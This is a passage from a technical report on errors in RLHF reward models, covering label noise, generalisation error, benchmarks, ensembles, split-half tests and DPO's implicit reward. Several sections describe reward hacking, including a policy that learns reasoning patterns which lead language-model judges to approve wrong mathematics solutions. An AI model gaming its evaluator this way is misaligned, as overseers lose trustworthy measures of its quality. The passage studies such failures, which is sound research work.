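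A score that has stopped rising may also be well below the ceiling. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) tested ten models on HH-RLHF, and the best reached 72% from the text alone. Adding four simple features (length, toxicity, whether the reply is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt) raised this to 83%. All four can be computed from the text, so the original model was not using all the information in its input. The gain is surprisingly large, though, because by the formula above, 83% is possible only if crowdworkers agree with each other on at least 72% of pairs, and Bai and colleagues found just 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers.

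Held-out accuracy gives an upper bound on random label error. No model can score higher than one that always predicts the majority label, so a score of 72% means that at most about 28% of the labels differ from the majority.

### Similar accuracy, different results

Even with perfect test labels, accuracy gives every misranked pair the same weight. The reward model in the earlier example gives a perfect score to the 0.25% of outputs that deserve 0. It misranks about 0.5% of random pairs, so its accuracy is 99.5%, yet best-of-1,024 returns a worthless output 92% of the time.

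Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how closely a reward model's accuracy correlates with the result of optimising against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they recorded the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and the gain in gold score from optimising against the proxy, as a fraction of the gain from optimising against the gold model itself. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO.

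Accuracy would predict the result exactly if the proxy's errors were normally distributed noise, independent of quality. If s is the share of any gain in score that is real, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s)/π

(The paper solves this relationship numerically, but it has this closed form.) Under this relationship, an accuracy of 75% means that half of any gain is real, and the gold score never falls. In the experiments, though, the gold score sometimes fell. It hardly dropped for any proxy when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but when the gold model was trained on 15% flipped labels, it dropped for nearly all of them, including proxies of similar accuracy. Some of the errors must therefore have been of a kind that accuracy doesn't measure.

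How well accuracy predicted results also depended on the test pairs. Accuracy on pairs of a middling output and a poor one best predicted best-of-n results, while accuracy on pairs of a very good output and a middling one best predicted PPO results. Wen, Lou and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO optimises harder, so the reward model has to be accurate on better outputs. Their ten reward models differed only in label flips, and accuracy may track differences less well among models with different bases and datasets.

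### Which benchmarks predict the result of optimisation?

More recent benchmarks have had mixed success in predicting how well reward models work in use. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick the one right answer out of four. Its scores correlated strongly with best-of-16 results across 113 reward models, but much less with PPO results across 17. When the reward model suited the policy, PPO raised the policy's average on nine tasks from 54.1 to around 60, with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5.

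Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped when used in PPO. Results fell sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Changing the base model doesn't change the labels, so label error alone can't explain the drop from mismatched base models. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself.

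*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tests a version of accuracy that ignores some harmless mistakes. Suppose a reward model gives the policy's outputs an average score of 1.0, but gives a good output 0.2 and a worse one 0.5. Ordinary accuracy counts this ranking as an error. The adjusted measure doesn't, because training generally makes outputs with below-average scores less likely, so the policy will probably not learn to produce the worse output. Across 13 reward models and four policies, the adjusted measure usually predicted the results of reinforcement learning better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4.

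Two other papers report weak correlations. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can predict individual users' preferences. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out their reasons before choosing.

| Work | Measure | Correlation with best-of-n | Correlation with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen, Lou and colleagues | RewardBench accuracy | 0.75 | 0.61 |
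| Malik and colleagues | RewardBench 2 score | 0.87 | Results level off |
| *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | Ordinary and adjusted accuracy | not tested | Below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *R-Align* | Accuracy on three benchmarks | not given | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| *Personalized RewardBench* | Its own score | 0.26 | 0.37 |

These figures are not strictly comparable because only some are rank correlations. A correlation also depends on how much the reward models differ. The 113 models included many weak ones, which are easy to tell from strong ones, whereas the models in *R-Align* all scored between 73% and 76% on the HelpSteer3 benchmark. On that benchmark, a score based on checking the models' stated reasons as well as their answers had a correlation of 0.947 with the results of RLHF. This may be because a model that picks the right answer for a bad reason goes wrong once the policy produces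 outputs where that reason no longer holds.

A low benchmark score doesn't distinguish generalisation error from label error. RewardBench 2 uses programs, AI judges and manual checks to determine the right answers, rather than the judgements of the people who labelled the reward model's training data. A model can therefore fail because it mispredicts its labellers' judgements, or because it correctly predicts judgements that are wrong.

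### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how accuracy changes as developers add labels of the same kind. If accuracy is still rising, the reward model is short of data, either because it has seen too few pairs or because random mistakes have diluted them. Systematic label error doesn't stop accuracy from rising, because the model gets better at predicting the shared mistake.

Randomly flipping 25% of the training labels shifts the curve about two doublings to the right. Doing the same to the test labels halves every measured gain.

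Shen and colleagues drew such curves for four public datasets. SafeRLHF had the steepest, with an average gain of 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling, depending on the model. On RewardBench, however, adding data often made no difference and sometimes made the reward model worse. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

If training on more labels raises accuracy on held-out pairs but not on other outputs, this suggests generalisation error that more labels of the same kind won't remove. But if the other outputs are judged by a different standard of correctness, as RewardBench's are, the labellers' systematic mistakes would also keep accuracy on them from rising.

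### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the outputs it gives an 80% chance of winning a paired comparison win 80% of the time, and likewise for other percentages. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual percentages. Exaggerated score leads affect calibration error, but not accuracy or the audit's counts of reversed preferences.

Calibration error can fall even when the training data gets worse. When Shen and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback, the error fell from 0.183 to 0.086. The flips pulled the predicted probabilities towards 50%, which would reduce the error if the model had been overconfident. For example, a model that predicts 95% but is right 78% of the time has a gap of 17 points. If the flips lower its prediction to 70% and its accuracy to 76%, the gap shrinks to 6 points.

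A model that gives every pair a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but useless. It can be detected by computing the training loss on held-out pairs, which stays at 0.693, the value for pure guessing. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that calibration error correlated only weakly with the results of optimisation (0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO).

Calibration tests also miss systematic label error. If 60% of labellers prefer a false answer and the reward model predicts 60%, the model is perfectly calibrated.

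### Transfer to other datasets

Testing a reward model on a different dataset shows how well it generalises to new prompts and styles of answer. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) also separated the effect of wrong labels from the difficulty of the transfer. They used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each, they trained a small reward model on the original labels, used it to relabel fresh pairs, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the new labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on the original labels.

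With Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness data, the results were:

| Training labels for the large model | Accuracy on Anthropic's data |
|---|---|
| Original labels, Anthropic's data | 72.6% |
| Original labels, HelpSteer3 | 61.0% |
| Small model's labels, HelpSteer3 | 54.4% |

In this transfer, moving between datasets lowered accuracy by 11.7 points, and using the small model's labels lowered it by another 6.6. The average drops across all 24 transfers were 5.22 and 1.15 points. On the dataset it was trained on, the model with the small model's labels was only 1.01 points behind, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed most of the problem.

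The small models were often nearly as accurate as the large ones, so they introduced few wrong labels. On UltraFeedback, for example, a small Qwen model scored 77.0% and the large one 77.4%. The results therefore don't show that generalisation error usually matters five times as much as label error.

The 5.22 points also include disagreement between labelling processes. Several human annotators judged each HelpSteer3 pair, while GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback. A reward model that predicted the human annotators' judgements perfectly would still lose accuracy on UltraFeedback wherever GPT-4 disagreed with them. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this disagreement from the effect of changes in prompts and answers. Doing so would require one dataset's labellers to judge a sample of the other's pairs.

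The paper's proposed remedy penalises the large model when its internal representations drift from those of the pretrained model. It reduced the damage done by the small model's labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. It did this without correcting any labels, which fits the earlier evidence that the damage from wrong labels appears mainly on unfamiliar outputs. The large models trained on the original labels didn't have this penalty, which might have reduced the 5.22 points too.

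### Pairs that differ in one feature

Datasets differ in many ways at once, but an experimenter can edit an answer to change only one feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) does this for features such as jargon. A language model rewrites an answer to contain more of the feature, then rewrites that version to remove the feature. Comparing the two rewrites is fairer than comparing one with the original, because both contain any quirks that rewriting introduces.

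The paper then collects human judgments on 100 pairs for each feature and calculates two rates. The skew rate is how often the reward model gives a higher score to the version with more of the feature. The miscalibration rate is how often the model's ranking differs from the human majority's.

The skew rate alone cannot show which error is present. Suppose a reward model favours the version with more jargon in 80% of pairs. If the labellers favour it in only 40%, the model has generalised badly. If they also favour it in 80%, the model may be predicting them correctly, and experts would have to decide whether the labellers are right. Even then, the model and the labellers may favour jargon in different pairs, so the miscalibration rate is also useful. With 100 pairs, either rate has a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The labels used for comparison must come from the same labelling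 process as the training labels.

Some of these biases have persisted despite years of work. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five high-quality reward models, along with newer ones towards the style of particular language models and the order of answers. They removed some of the simpler biases by adjusting the reward model's internal representations, using very few labels. Like the sycophancy remedy discussed earlier, this adjustment would work on either kind of error, so its success doesn't reveal which was present.

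Experimenters have to think of a feature before they can test it, so researchers have begun to automate the search for features. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from 50 pairs for each reward model and generates possible reasons for the model's choices. It keeps a reason only if the model disagreed with the human preference on that pair and edits in both directions change the score as expected. The edits guard against explanations that only sound plausible. But requiring disagreement with the human preference excludes any bias that the labellers share. The search can therefore find generalisation error but will miss most systematic label error, and a few of its findings may come from pairs that the labeller got wrong by accident.

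### Automatic detection of bad labels

Several tools search for wrong labels without asking anyone to judge the outputs again. Cleanlab, an open-source library, trains a model on part of the data, predicts the labels of the rest, and flags labels that differ from the model's confident predictions. Pan and colleagues used it to check five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, which consists of Reddit answers.

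The two highest figures are for datasets of comparisons, and the way the team prepared the data may have inflated both figures. They checked 321,600 samples from HH-RLHF, twice its 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that they split each pair into a "good" answer and a "bad" one. A good answer that lost to a better one would then be labelled "bad", even though the comparison was correct.

This effect alone could be large. Suppose every comparison is correct and the two answers in each pair are drawn at random. An answer better than a fraction u of all answers then wins with probability u. Someone who knew every answer's exact rank and called the top half good and the bottom half bad would still contradict 25% of the labels.

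The text-only model that Oprea and Bâra tested matched 72% of the comparisons in HH-RLHF, which is another reason to doubt that 39% of them departed from the labellers' majority. If that many did, no reward model could match more than 61%.

Even with better preparation, a detector of this kind flags labels that the model disagrees with, and the model may be the one that is wrong. Suppose 5% of labels are slips and the model is wrong on 18% of pairs, independently of the slips. The model and the label then disagree on 21.2% of pairs, but the label is wrong in only about a fifth of these. If 25% of labels are slips, that proportion rises to 60%. Flagging only the disagreements where the model is confident helps, except when the model is confidently wrong.

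Removing the flagged labels can then make generalisation error worse. In a dataset where the longer answer is usually better, a model may learn to reward length. The detector will then flag the few pairs in which labellers correctly preferred the shorter answer, even though those labels could have corrected the model. Pan and colleagues use the flagged share to set how much of the data their training method leaves out, so an overestimate would make it discard correct labels.

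Systematic label error also causes the detector to flag correct labels as errors. If 60% of labellers prefer a false answer, the model learns to score that answer higher, and the detector flags the other 40% of labels.

It is safer to use the flags to decide which pairs to label again. If several ordinary labellers contradict the recorded label, it was probably a slip. If they confirm it, the model has misjudged what they prefer. As in the audit, experts should also check some of the pairs on which the model and the labels agree.

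## What does disagreement between reward models reveal?

Developers can also look for errors by training several reward models and comparing their scores, which requires no new labels. Where the models disagree about an output, at least one must be wrong about what labellers would say. Models that agree may still all be making the same mistake. Systematic label error usually produces agreement, because every model learns it from the same labelling process.

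### The split-half test

Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons into two halves and trained a reward model on each. They optimised policies against one of these, the train model, and used the other, the test model, only to score the results. The two models' scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model scored the policy higher than the test model did. (To give the scores a common zero, the team first subtracted each model's average on a held-out set.)

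Both scores contain the target reward, the labellers' systematic error and any generalisation error that the two models share. These cancel in the subtraction, which leaves

train score − test score = (train model's own error) − (test model's own error)

Optimisation favours outputs that the train model overrates, but not outputs that only the test model overrates, so the test model's own error should stay near zero on average. A growing gap between the two models' scores therefore shows that the policy is exploiting errors specific to the train model.

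Suppose that after optimisation, the train model scores the policy's outputs at 3.0 on average and the test model scores them at 2.2. Labellers would score them at 1.5 on average, and the correct average is 1.0. The train model's total error is therefore 2.0, but the gap between the two models is only 0.8. The gap doesn't include the other 1.2, of which 0.7 is generalisation error that both models share and 0.5 is systematic label error.

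The gap also includes some error caused by random label error, because the two halves contain different labelling mistakes. It therefore can't show whether the train model had too few labels or too many noisy ones. Since each model learned from only half the data, its errors are probably larger than those of a model trained on all of it.

Bai and colleagues ran the test with seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. Larger test models also distinguished more sharply between good and bad policies. They conclude that larger reward models are more robust. This is plausible, but a large test model may share more errors with a large train model than with a small one, which would make the large train model look more robust than it is.

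They also warn that the two halves may fail in correlated ways. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of the team's final policies, they found much less improvement than the reward model's scores had predicted, which gives some reason for concern. Some of that shortfall had other causes, such as differences between the test and training conversations.

### Noisy judgements or too little data?

With an ensemble of several reward models, a developer can try to separate uncertainty due to noisy judgements from uncertainty due to lack of data. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, describes a standard way to do this using entropy. For a predicted probability p that output A beats output B, the entropy in bits is

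H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a prediction p, in bits, is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the prediction is certain. An ensemble's total uncertainty is the entropy of its members' average prediction. The part due to noise is the average entropy of the members' individual predictions, and the rest is due to lack of data.

| Predicted chance that A wins | Total | Noise | Lack of data |
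|---|---|---|---|
| All members give 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half give 0.1, half give 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| All members give 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

If every member correctly gives 0.5, labellers are evenly divided on the pair, and more labels would only confirm it. But the members might also all give 0.5 because none of them has learned anything about such pairs. In that case, the calculation counts uncertainty caused by a lack of data as noise.

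If half the members give 0.1 and half give 0.9, each is fairly confident but they can't all be right, so new labels on this pair would be useful.

Now suppose that all members give a probability of 0.9 that labellers prefer A, but B is the better output. The members agree, so there is no disagreement to measure. If labellers in fact prefer B, every member has generalised badly. If 90% of labellers wrongly prefer A, every member has predicted them perfectly. The entropies are the same in both cases, and would also be the same if A were better.

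The split should help developers choose which pairs to label, since labels are wasted on pairs where people are divided. Gleave and Irving (2022) tested this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, using human comparisons of summaries. They built an ensemble from one pretrained model with 417 million parameters, giving each member a new final layer and a different resampling of the data. A reward model trained on 4,096 pairs chosen because the members disagreed most on them was no more accurate than one trained on pairs chosen at random.

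Gleave and Irving tested whether disagreement within an ensemble of reward models tracks the ensemble's error. They trained another reward model on all the human data and used it to generate the labels, so they knew exactly how noisy each pair's label was. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so good calibration doesn't show that disagreement is informative. They suspected that the ensemble's members were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained model.

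### Ensembles from different pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues tested this explanation with their 25 reward models for each task and size, which came from five pretraining seeds and five fine-tuning seeds. They built some ensembles from models that shared a pretraining run and others from models that did not. On summarisation, with the largest reward models and best-of-n sampling, the win rates against the starting policy were:

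| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds, one pretraining run | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining runs | 90.0% |

The team made these comparisons using a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, so that model may have shared some of the ensembles' errors. They therefore also used a prompted language model that had not been trained on that data. The ensembles scored better with this evaluator too, but it showed more overoptimisation under reinforcement learning than the larger reward model had.

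Varying the pretraining seed did not remove every error. Eisenstein and colleagues found several habits that all members of an ensemble rewarded:

- Assistant answers increasingly took the form of lists. About 8% of the answers in the preference data contained a list, compared with roughly half after optimisation against the ensemble.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied about twice as much of the original.
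- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

Ensemble members may disagree about outputs near the boundary between good and bad, but extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data. In that region, agreement is weak evidence that a score is right.

The reward models' shared preference for lists looks like generalisation error, because lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected answers. But nobody asked the original labellers to judge the new answers, and AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers did tend to prefer lists.

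For the factual summaries, by contrast, the reward models may have predicted the labels correctly, because a short, vague summary does contain fewer claims that could be wrong. Those labels covered only consistency with the source. If the developers also want informative summaries, the labelling process omits part of the target, and every reward model trained on its labels will omit it too.

### How reliable are current uncertainty estimates?

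*RewardUQ* compared four ways of estimating uncertainty: an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of lightly fine-tuned models, randomly dropping parts of the network's internal representation, and a Bayesian version of the final layer. It ranked them using a score that rises with confident correct predictions on RewardBench and falls with confident wrong ones.

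No method was consistently best. The model's size and starting point mattered most. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence in larger models.

A good starting model may also make shared errors harder to find. If 20 small networks take the same frozen representation as input, they can't disagree about anything it leaves out. *RewardUQ* did not test the uncertainty estimates in reinforcement learning, where training would push the policy towards such gaps.

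In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models with different random seeds on labels from a gold reward model. The correlation between the models' disagreement and the gold score was only −0.05 on the starting policy's outputs, but −0.70 on the unusual outputs of a policy trained to find responses that one model scored highly and the other scored low. That training objective accounts for some of the stronger correlation, but the result still suggests that large disagreements are a useful warning, while small ones are a poor guide to quality.

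### Why agreement cannot certify a score

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no calculation using only the ensemble members' scores can identify an error they all share. If an output's true quality were higher by some amount c and every member's error were lower by c, every score would stay the same, and so would every average and disagreement. Developers need outside evidence, such as expert labels or a checkable answer, to tell the two situations apart.

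Shared errors also limit what an ensemble can gain from more members. If each of J members has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error in their mean score has variance

σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 0.6σ², about as much as 1.7 independent members would. Even an unlimited number could not reduce it below 0.5σ². Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a policy optimised against an ensemble of n members approaches the best achievable target reward at a rate of 1/√n, but only if the individual reward models are unbiased.

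In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. But Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned model, and any noise in that reference is indistinguishable from an error shared by all four models. The true figure may therefore be higher. An audit has the same problem if its experts are inconsistent. Using two references with independent errors would remove the bias, though the errors of two similar language models would probably not be independent.

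*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows how a policy can exploit errors that evaluators share. It used several language models to judge solutions to mathematics problems and trained a policy on their combined score. Accuracy improved at first, then fell while the score kept rising, because the policy had found patterns of reasoning that led most of the evaluators to approve wrong solutions.

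### Turning disagreement into a penalty

Developers can also lower the reward for outputs on which the reward models disagree. Coste and colleagues did this by replacing the ensemble's mean score with either its minimum score or the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a formula that connects these three rules:

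−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

Here r is a member's score and E is the average over members. In the derivation, an opponent can shift weight towards members with low scores, subject to a penalty of β times the KL divergence from equal weights. The opponent's best choice is to weight each member in proportion to e^(−r/β), and substituting those weights gives the formula.

When β is very large, the penalty on shifting the weights keeps them almost unchanged, so the result is close to the mean. When β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula becomes the variance penalty, the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 1/(2β). For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same β here as in the policy's KL penalty, but they note that the two play different roles.

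The table applies each rule to two sets of five scores.

| Rule | 2, 2, 2, 2, −1 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| Formula, β = 10 | 1.32 | 2.00 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.68 | 2.00 |
| Formula, β = 1 | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| Formula, β = 0.1 | −0.84 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | −1.00 | 2.00 |

The variance penalty can be too severe when β is small. At β = 0.1, λ is 5 and the combined score is −5.8, far below the lowest score from any member. The variance is also hard to estimate from only five members, with a typical relative error of about 71%.

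Rules more elaborate than averaging don't always help. Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five reward models to choose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Averaging all five models' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one model, but no other rule clearly beat averaging. Only about 3% of the candidate answers were correct, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference.

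None of these rules corrects systematic label error. Suppose labellers overrate answers with invented court cases by 2.5, and every reward model learns to do the same. The mean and minimum scores for those answers rise by 2.5, and the variance stays the same. The formula's result also rises by 2.5, because the shared error factors out of the average as e^(−2.5/β). The rules also fail to correct generalisation error that all the reward models share, for the same reason.

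A penalty for disagreement can even raise the relative score of an error that the members share. If it lowers the scores of good but unusual answers on which the members disagree, training will push the policy more towards the invented cases, on which they agree.

Accounting for disagreement between people as well doesn't solve this problem. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the reward where the ensemble's members or simulated annotators disagree. In small simulated tasks, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%. Singha explicitly assumes that large errors in the reward occur only where uncertainty is substantial. That assumption fails when labellers confidently share a misconception, because neither they nor the models trained on their labels disagree.

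### Which test detects which error?

In the table below, "detects" means a test can isolate the error, "confuses" means the error affects the result but other causes could produce the same one, and "misses" means the test gives no sign of the error. As in the audit, generalisation error here includes damage from random mistakes in the training labels.

| Test | Random label error | Systematic label error | Generalisation error |
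|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated labels on the same pairs | Detects | Misses | Misses |
| Audit with ordinary labellers and experts | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Reward model compared with experts only | Confuses | Confuses | Confuses |
| Retraining on several sets of new labels | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Relabelling the latest outputs with the same labellers | Confuses | Misses | Detects |
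| Several labellers per question with a known answer | Detects | Detects | Misses |
| Planted errors, judged by labellers and reward model | Confuses | Detects | Detects |
| Judges with and without assistance | Misses | Detects if the assistance helps | Misses |
| Held-out accuracy | Confuses | Misses | Confuses |
| Learning curve on held-out pairs | Confuses | Misses | Confuses |
| Calibration on held-out pairs | Confuses | Misses | Confuses |
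| Outside benchmark or another dataset | Confuses | Confuses | Confuses |
| Edited pairs compared with the labellers' majority | Confuses | Misses | Detects |
| Automatic search for wrong labels | Confuses | Confuses | Confuses |
| Gap between split-half models | Confuses | Misses | Detects only what the models don't share |
| Ensemble disagreement, or the lack-of-data part of entropy | Confuses | Misses | Detects only what the members don't share |
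| Noise part of entropy | Confuses | Misses | Confuses |

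## Does the distinction hold without a separate reward model or human labels?

The tests in this table are for systems in which people label outputs and a separate reward model learns from the labels. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids the separate reward model by training the policy directly on the comparisons, and a language model can replace the human judges. Both errors still occur with these changes, but generalisation error arises in a different part of the system and some of the tests no longer work.

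### The implicit reward in DPO

DPO builds on the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which an output's probability is proportional to π₀(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. It is the same for both outputs in a comparison, so it cancels. DPO puts what remains into the usual Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the policy directly:

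−log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)])

The implicit reward is β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. With β = 0.1, an output that training has made ten times more likely has an implicit reward of 0.23, and one that it has made ten times less likely has −0.23.

The three-term split applies to this r̂ as it does to any other, but its errors can do harm sooner. A separate reward model can overrate an output for months without harm if no policy finds it. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that a DPO policy is always the KL-penalised optimum of its own implicit reward, so if the implicit reward overrates an output, the policy already produces it too often. Tien and colleagues could score a robot's bad behaviour with the reward model to see whether the reward or the policy was at fault. DPO doesn't allow this check, because the reward and the policy are the same network, and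 any behaviour that training has made more common gets a positive implicit reward.

Generalisation error in DPO therefore consists of probability that moves to or from outputs nobody compared. Suppose a policy gives each answer in a pair a 10% chance, and training lowers the preferred answer to 1% and the rejected one to 0.01%. The preferred answer's lead in implicit reward rises from 0 to 0.46, so the loss improves, yet 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other outputs. Researchers call this fall in both probabilities likelihood displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the lack of normalisation in the implicit reward, which means that unseen responses are not taken into account.

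Label noise can make this worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers, where one label ranks the first above the second and another ranks the second above the first. If the starting policy gives these two answers equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained policy does too. A policy that gives them 50% each minimises the loss, but so does one that gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%.

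### Do implicit rewards generalise worse than explicit ones?

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of reward from the same six language models, using the same data and loss. The table shows average accuracy on new pairs.

| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
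| Chat | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics test | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Within each row, the two models learned from identical labels, so the difference must come from how they generalise. Implicit rewards do worse when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. They do as well or better when the subject changes, though the paper leaves open why.

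The proposed explanation is that the two kinds of model score different things. An explicit reward model scores the language model's internal representation of the whole answer, which mostly encodes meaning, so training on one answer raises the scores of other answers with the same meaning. An implicit reward model adds up the log-probabilities of individual tokens, so an update that favours certain tokens can lower the score of an answer that makes the same point in other words. Razin and colleagues tested this with a few handwritten answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement. Both kinds of model ranked the original wordings perfectly, but on paraphrases the explicit models kept 100% accuracy while the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far worse than guessing.

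They also prove a version of the result for one-token answers and frozen representations. In that setting, an implicit reward stays at exactly 50% accuracy on answers that did not appear in training, however long training lasts, while an explicit reward can succeed if the representations are well organised. Real answers are much longer than one token, but the experiments used ordinary text and updated every parameter.

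Another explanation was that an implicit reward is harder to learn, because the same network must also learn to write good answers. Razin and colleagues tested this on the problem of finding a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start, where solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward picked the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, though its language model never generated a correct route.

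Poor generalisation can also limit the effect of wrong labels. Puri and Prakash used DPO to train the underlying language models on the 1,000 reversed medical or financial pairs from their reward-model experiment. Llama's preference for harmful answers across all eight domains rose from 25% to between 67% and 71%, and Qwen's from 23% to about 30%. All the reward models trained on those pairs exceeded 87%. The comparison is imperfect because they measured the language models' preferences by the likelihood of each answer, not by the implicit reward. Still, a model that ties what it learns to particular words may generalise less from wrong labels, just as it does from right ones.

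### Overoptimisation in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues trained summarisation models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They varied β to allow more or less movement from the starting policy, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted these curves well, though a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. Win rates fell soonest for the smallest models and hardly fell at all for the largest model trained with IPO.

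When the constraint on the policy was loosest, quality often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The policy had not yet seen any comparison twice, so repetition cannot have caused the decline that followed. The experiment doesn't separate generalisation error from label error any further, because the labels came from people and may have contained mistakes that a looser constraint amplified.

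There is evidence against the coverage explanation here too. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which methods that learn from a fixed dataset deteriorated more than methods that sample from the current policy. In those experiments, neither the coverage nor the quality of the data convincingly explained the gap. The paper's tentative explanation is that the penalty for leaving the starting policy works badly when training never samples the policy's own outputs.

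### DPO with noisy labels

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, prove a guarantee for DPO and its relatives when a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. They assume that prompts form two clusters in the model's representation space, one for each correct response, and that training stops after a limited number of steps. If there are enough comparisons, the share of new pairs ranked wrongly is at most a constant times

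exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

where d is the number of dimensions and γ measures how tightly each cluster is packed. With 512 dimensions, the exponential is about 10^−15 for γ = 1 but 0.47 for γ = 1/8, which guarantees almost nothing. For loosely packed clusters, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), up to logarithmic factors. The noise factor is the same as in the earlier arithmetic for flipped labels, and halving γ quadruples the requirement.

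Im and Li's experiments agree with the theory. They trained Llama models on statements about AI behaviour and found that accuracy stayed high at higher noise levels when the model's representations clearly separated the two sides. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model had the clearest separation and tolerated noise best, while a 3-billion-parameter model was worst on both measures.

The guarantee covers new prompts from the same two clusters, with the same two possible responses. It doesn't cover new responses, where Razin and colleagues found implicit rewards weakest and where DPO's generalisation error causes harm. It also doesn't cover mistakes that labellers share.

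### When a judge supplies the labels

A language model can also act as the judge, following written principles or a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. If its verdicts train a reward model, the distinction still holds, with the language model as the labeller. The label reward h is then based on the judge's average verdict, so the judge's mistakes are label error.

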